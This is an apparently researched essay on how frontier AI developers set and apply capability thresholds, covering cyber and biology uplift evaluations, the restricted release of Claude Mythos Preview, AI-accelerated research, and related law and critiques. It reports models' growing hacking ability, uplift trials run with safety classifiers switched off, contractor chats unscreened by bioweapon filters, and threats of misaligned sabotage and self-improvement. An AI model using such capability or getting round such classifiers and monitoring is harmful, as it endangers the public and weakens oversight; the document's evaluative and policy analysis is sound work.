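| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
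| Evidence | Evaluations and other evidence, brought together in a risk report | Evaluations and expert judgment | "Early warning" evaluations, expert assessments, experience after release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal "governance function" |
| What follows | The company's planned safeguards, with a stricter set recommended for the industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | A written safety case before release, and a recommended level of security |

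None of these thresholds is a score on a particular test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create new routes. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Two honest evaluators could read the same results and disagree about whether a model meets either company's definition.

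Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" come closest to a numerical cutoff. They can use test scores and should be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. Staff then investigate how close the model is to that level. If they conclude that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but the company that decides whether it was would also have to pay for the safeguards. A critic objects more broadly in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

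Competitors' behaviour can also affect the outcome. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether rival models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, though its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must then approve the risk report. The same ability can therefore require different safeguards at different times, much as the pass mark for grammar schools once varied between English counties with the supply of places.

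Anthropic's policy has the most extensive provisions for outside review. It requires a full outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private.

### One threshold from scenario to safeguard

In August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The case shows how a company goes from imagining a danger to imposing a restriction.

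OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

No company can test this on a real power grid, so evaluators use substitutes such as security puzzles, copies of real software and simulated networks. These tasks leave out part of the construct. For example, a simulated network may have nobody defending it. The tasks also reach saturation, meaning they become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the systems being tested.

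The score also depends on how the evaluator elicits the model's abilities, including how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but if attempts are independent, the model has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. An attacker can keep trying, so the higher figure may be more relevant to the danger. Google DeepMind tries to account for this by giving models the tools and computing time that real users are likely to give them.

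OpenAI's announcement contained no scores or pass mark. It cited expert opinion and several days of internal evaluations, from which the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. This standard requires much less evidence than showing that the model had reached the threshold. A model that fails a task thirty times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. As in the California and Chicago cases on special classes, the wording determines who has to prove the case. Here the company had to show that Astra was below the threshold and could not do so.

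The last step was to choose safeguards. OpenAI's framework required them during development at the Critical level, but a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version did not specify them. OpenAI worked them out once it needed them. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused work that did not meet the new security rules, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

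Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The judgment about Astra contributed to delays and extra computing before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model.

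### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers for their models, based mainly on capabilities, and explain in advance which levels of risk they will accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

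California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

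New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies must still report safety incidents faster in New York, within 72 hours rather than the 15 days California allows for most incidents.

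All of these rules make companies write their own thresholds, and none names a level of ability at which development or release must stop. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it must decide case by case. The American approach makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own promises. It also gives companies a reason to promise little, since precise, strict thresholds are easier to break. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It treats that policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate document.

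### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Legislators did set a number for deciding which models the laws cover. It refers to training compute, the total number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California and New York use 10²⁶, and apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A common approximation for language models is:

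training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training it therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one.

A company can estimate compute before training starts, and poor elicitation cannot make it look smaller. But compute goes out of date quickly as a measure of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a model that had it could fall well below the Californian threshold. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers,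 and any model may do better with more time to work on a problem.

These weaknesses matter less if the threshold is used only to decide who has to run tests. The EU lets a company argue that a model above its threshold is not dangerous, and lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below it. The weaknesses would matter far more if a law treated every model under a certain size as safe.

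Some researchers have suggested a measure closer to ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

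### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to offer to the general public because of its hacking ability. The model had solved every task Anthropic gave it from a standard set of security puzzles, so the set could no longer measure its ability. Anthropic learned more from a harder test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Mythos Preview turned such flaws into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

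The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed them all. The institute cautioned that its network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before others had similar tools. No threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* led to this decision. Version 3.1, in force at the time, had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company stated that the policy had not required the restriction. The evaluations influenced the decision, but a company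 with the same policy and results could have released the model.

Some security researchers suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

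Discovery is harder to measure because the number of flaws a model finds depends on how much code it searches and how much its users spend. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, compared with 22 from an earlier project with Opus 4.6, but those totals measure a difference between the models only if the two searches were equally thorough. The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though it had shown them the relevant code, which removed much of the work of searching. The Firefox test of exploitation was a better comparison because both models started from known flaws.

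The model's clear gain in exploiting flaws was a reason for Anthropic to keep it from attackers. The benefit of giving it to defenders first depended more on whether it could find flaws they would otherwise have missed. On Epoch AI's reading, the case for restricting the model was therefore stronger than the evidence about how much Project Glasswing would achieve. The restriction on this class of model lasted only until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

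### Amodei's proposal and its critics

By the end of the year, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for decisions of this kind to be governed by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He opposed a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

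In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the technology writer Parekh (2026) describes a system in which government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine advanced models for biological, cyber, national-security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers that a qualified agency block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train.

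Unlike SB 53, this rule would have someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its own research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. An agency with the same evidence would face the same problem, and its mistakes could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would help companies challenge a ruling, but it would not make the tests more accurate.

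David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the large companies they are supposed to control. He argued that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought these checks would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

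An exemption for small companies, like the one in SB 53, would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would be hard to keep if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop. If a small company could train or adapt a model past a serious threshold, exempting it would leave the danger in place, while including it would impose the costs Sacks describes. His objection therefore matters more as training becomes more efficient.

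Others distrusted the proposer. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A law with outside testers partly addresses that concern, provided the companies do not choose the tests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the plan was too weak. He wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible and an international agreement to slow development, because he doubted that a year or two would be enough to make very advanced systems safe.

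Congress had not passed any of this by early December 2026. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans but that Democratic leaders supported a bill. Their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, but the bill would still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

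## Biology tests and laboratory trials, 2024 to 2026

Companies' biological thresholds concern what a person could do with an AI system's help, but it is much easier to test whether the system answers biology questions correctly. By 2025 the best models answered such questions better than most specialists, and companies strengthened their safeguards partly for that reason. Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI helped novices, and their results were very different. In one trial the novices answered questions on a computer, and in the other they worked in a laboratory.

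### The Virology Capabilities Test

Early studies found little uplift from AI. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students researched steps in creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND study that year also found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*.

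Models were improving quickly, however. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first matched the institute's experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and the best later models scored up to 60% above them.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) appeared in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. For each question, the test-taker must select all the true statements from a list and no others.

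Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. They averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts, even on questions from their own specialities.

The experts' score understates how often they judged individual statements correctly, because one mistake loses the whole question. If a question has five statements and a virologist gets each one right 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. On the same assumptions, o3 got about 85% of the statements right, so its lead over the experts was smaller than a score twice theirs suggests.

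The VCT tests whether a model can recognise true statements about laboratory work. To benefit from that ability, a novice must also know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the work by hand. Much as the army tests partly measured recruits' schooling, the VCT may partly measure how much virology was in a model's training data. SecureBio is a non-profit that helped to create the test. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe its recent work as moving beyond "does the model know biology" to whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

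### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's later policy, gives the current version of that threshold, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them.

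Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which people with AI did noticeably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon than people without it. Company trials of this kind had been very small, some with eight to ten participants.

Anthropic had outlined the protections in 2024. Separate AI models, called classifiers, would screen requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Other models would scan for patterns of misuse afterwards, and staff would quickly close any loophole that users found. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. The company also planned stronger security against theft of the model.

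OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the system as having High biological capability and applied the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions were reasonable given what the companies knew. A company does not have to believe a model is dangerous to restrict it, because a missing safeguard could contribute to many deaths, while a needless one inconveniences some biologists. The decisions are not evidence that the models had reached the threshold, though people sometimes cite them that way.

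The precaution was also less complete than it appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not cover contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. Anthropic searched their conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

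### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several leading AI models with novices who had only ordinary internet search. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest set.

Ten of the 57 participants had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task.

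Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. If novices start at 5%, the interval corresponds to between 12% and 27% accuracy with AI.

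| Problem set | Average score, internet only | Average score, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI did not help. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that not having to search for it removed much of the advantage of having AI. But only about 15 people took part, so a moderate gain or loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

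Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the VCT they averaged 27.7%, against the experts' 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts had.

The main result is probably sound, because AI helped on seven of the eight sets, often by a wide margin. How well the result applies to other people is less certain, because only ten participants answered the written questions, the researchers did not randomise them, and some had previously worked on testing AI models.

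The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. Some participants may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a person using it will do, even when the task is only to answer questions.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the figure comes from automated labelling of participants' notes, which would count anyone who met no refusal, or did not mention one, as having had no difficulty. The same labelling found AI refusals in the notes of 22% of participants working without AI, so some of the labels must be doubtful.

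### Novices in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had been short or involved at most ten people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

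An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course on using AI. They then worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

The five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and let them try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

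The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance: whether a participant completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

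The *P* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. For the main outcome, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where participants with access to it succeeded about six days sooner. This result is suggestive, but the researchers compared several tasks and counted participants in two ways, which made it more likely that one comparison would look significant by chance.

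The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group. These 21 results are not independent, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised a further analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

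Participants' accounts help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner but did not choose the right ones more often. By the eighth week, they believed less strongly that AI was helping them, while the group without AI had become more confident that it would have helped.

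### What the null result rules out

The main problem was the low success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the researchers saw without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

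Given a success rate of 6.6% without AI, the interval is consistent with a rate between about 2% and 17% with AI. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI substantially helped participants, or even that it substantially hindered them.

The laboratory result does count against a benefit as large as the one measured at the computer. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group, or 17 to 18 people, would have finished. Only four did, and a rate of 23% lies outside the interval. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly expand what these novices could do in eight weeks. It does not rule out a smaller effect or a larger effect on more skilled people, and it does not show what later models can do.

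### Which question each test answers

Hong and colleagues see the gap between test scores and laboratory results as a reason to check AI risk assessments against physical laboratory work. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know the right terms or recognise a bad answer. On this reading, a high VCT score is weak evidence of what an untrained person could make.

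Others think trials with novices are falsely reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by watching others, should not be relied on as a barrier to building weapons. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can overcome such barriers, but not how often people succeed. It also doesn't show how much AI would help, because he didn't use it.

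The age of the models is a stronger reason to think that Hong's trial understates the present danger. They are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer of the errors with genetic sequences that held their participants back. Users are also becoming more skilled. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, participants who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

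The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company deciding whether to restrict a model needs a cautious estimate of what its most capable users could do, because the few people who would attempt an attack may be more skilled and persistent than the average student. Tests of the model alone and trials with experts both help with this. Anyone estimating how many more people could now do such work needs trials like Hong's. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

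Even a novice who succeeded in the trial would have been far from building a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic now assesses known and novel weapons separately. It is unsure whether its strongest models can help people with basic training make known weapons, but it treats them as if they can. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to make such weapons.

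Until 26 May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Anthropic then changed it to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, to match its main concern more closely.

Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that finding would have put the model very close to the threshold, if not over it.

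In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic also concluded that its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists the report's evidence as realistic biological tasks, uplift trials, comparisons with expert performance and experts' impressions. The report also cites the 1.42 estimate from Hong's trial.

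Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April, using expert testers, two uplift trials and automated tests, only one of which concerned novel weapons. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. This evidence is newer than Hong's and comes from more skilled people, but it again measures planning on paper.

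The August report also estimated the danger by multiplying probabilities. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts to develop an exceptionally dangerous novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he reports. The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, and most of the uncertainty concerns people's intentions, which no test of a model can measure.

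Anthropic rated the risk as low but stressed its uncertainty. Mowshowitz accepts the rating for now but thinks the new threshold covers only one of the ways AI could contribute to a novel weapon. He also doubts Anthropic's argument that the models' poor strategic judgment limits the danger, since a group might need help with only one technical problem.

The argument for the new wording is good. Almost any useful research tool gives biologists significant help, so the old threshold might have covered models that added little to the danger. But Anthropic changed the wording shortly before it had to classify a model that the old threshold might have covered. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report.

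The change affected the official classification more than the safeguards. gentic.news points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons although it had found only the known-weapons threshold crossed. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, Anthropic again placed the model below the novel-weapons threshold "with some uncertainty" and kept Fable 5's biological safeguards.

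## The threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic redefined another threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building better models, they could improve faster than people can test them or prepare safeguards. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating such research. In November it announced that it had met the redefined threshold. METR, the research organisation that had compared companies' safety policies, disputed Anthropic's reasoning before and after the change.

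### The staff survey

Anthropic had tested its models' research ability with sets of technical tasks, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them by February. Anthropic's risk report that month therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

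Five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimates on reflection.

METR saw the survey questions and summaries of these exchanges, and published its criticisms in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR said Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below half and one had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

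METR considered the small sample a minor problem and the answer options a significant one. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it impossible. The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but people may find it more awkward to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form.

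METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Much of that evidence arrived after Anthropic had released the model. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A survey that is right about a weak model could produce the same result for a stronger one, even if that result were wrong.

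### From full automation to twice the pace

METR also objected to Anthropic's choice of what to rule out. The February report considered whether a model could fully automate the work needed for research. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

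The version of the policy that took effect in July covers this case. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarises the new threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the work rather than from more compute or other inputs.

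Anthropic had already found the older question hard to answer. When it explained the survey, it said it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". The July wording replaced a judgment about what one model could do with an estimate of how fast the company was progressing. Speed is easier to quantify, but people can disagree about the scale, the baseline and the cause of any change. Crossing the threshold can require Anthropic to obtain a full outside review, so the classification matters even if the company rates the danger as low.

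### How many test scores become one number

Anthropic tracks progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. A single test cannot cover several years of progress because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100% on an easy test.

Indices of this kind borrow a method that psychologists use to compare pupils who sat different examinations. Each model has an ability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which describes how quickly scores rise with ability:

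expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 180 should score 95%. Another ten points of ability would add only three percentage points, a gain that random variation can easily hide. At that level the test is close to saturation, and the index needs results from harder tests.

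An index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, but they cancel out when a researcher divides one rate of progress by another. The distortion does not cancel out if some parts of the scale are stretched more than others. The military's faulty 1976 scale did not change any recruit's rank. Similarly, an index that exaggerated the differences between the newest models would still rank them correctly, but it would make progress look too fast.

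Researchers look for acceleration by plotting scores against time, fitting one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and dividing the second slope by the first. Epoch AI has also fitted several kinds of curve to past data and compared how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including its own index. The cause appeared to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

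An invented example shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of data. A company's best models gain 12 points in one year and 16 in the next. In the third year its public models gain 26 points, but counting an unreleased model raises the gain to 32.

| Baseline | Ratio, public models only | Ratio, with the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| First year (12 points) | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Both years (14 a year) | 1.9 | 2.3 |
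| Second year (16 points) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If AI contributed little to research in the second year, the baseline under Anthropic's definition is 16, and the pace has doubled only if the unreleased model is counted. If AI was already contributing a good deal by then, the baseline is 12, and the pace has more than doubled with or without that model.

Unreleased models are good evidence of how far a company has got, but they can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a company improves by 16 points every year and finishes each model three months before releasing it. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by completion, 15 months of progress appear to fit into the last year. The company seems to have gained 20 points that year, 25% more than its actual pace.

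### METR's estimate

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they looked at data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

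Most of the public evidence comes from AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used this index to estimate a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. In its overall conclusion, METR said it would not be surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. Based on the index alone, the true ratio is about as likely to be below two as above it.

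When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks these models rule out the argument that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, though someone looking only at public models could still make it.

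However, a jump can occur alongside a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) posted new versions of METR's graph on the forum LessWrong. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the new line started ten weeks later. dprkay suspects that the pace has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

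### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The researchers it quoted did not all agree. By dprkay's count, two out of eleven named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

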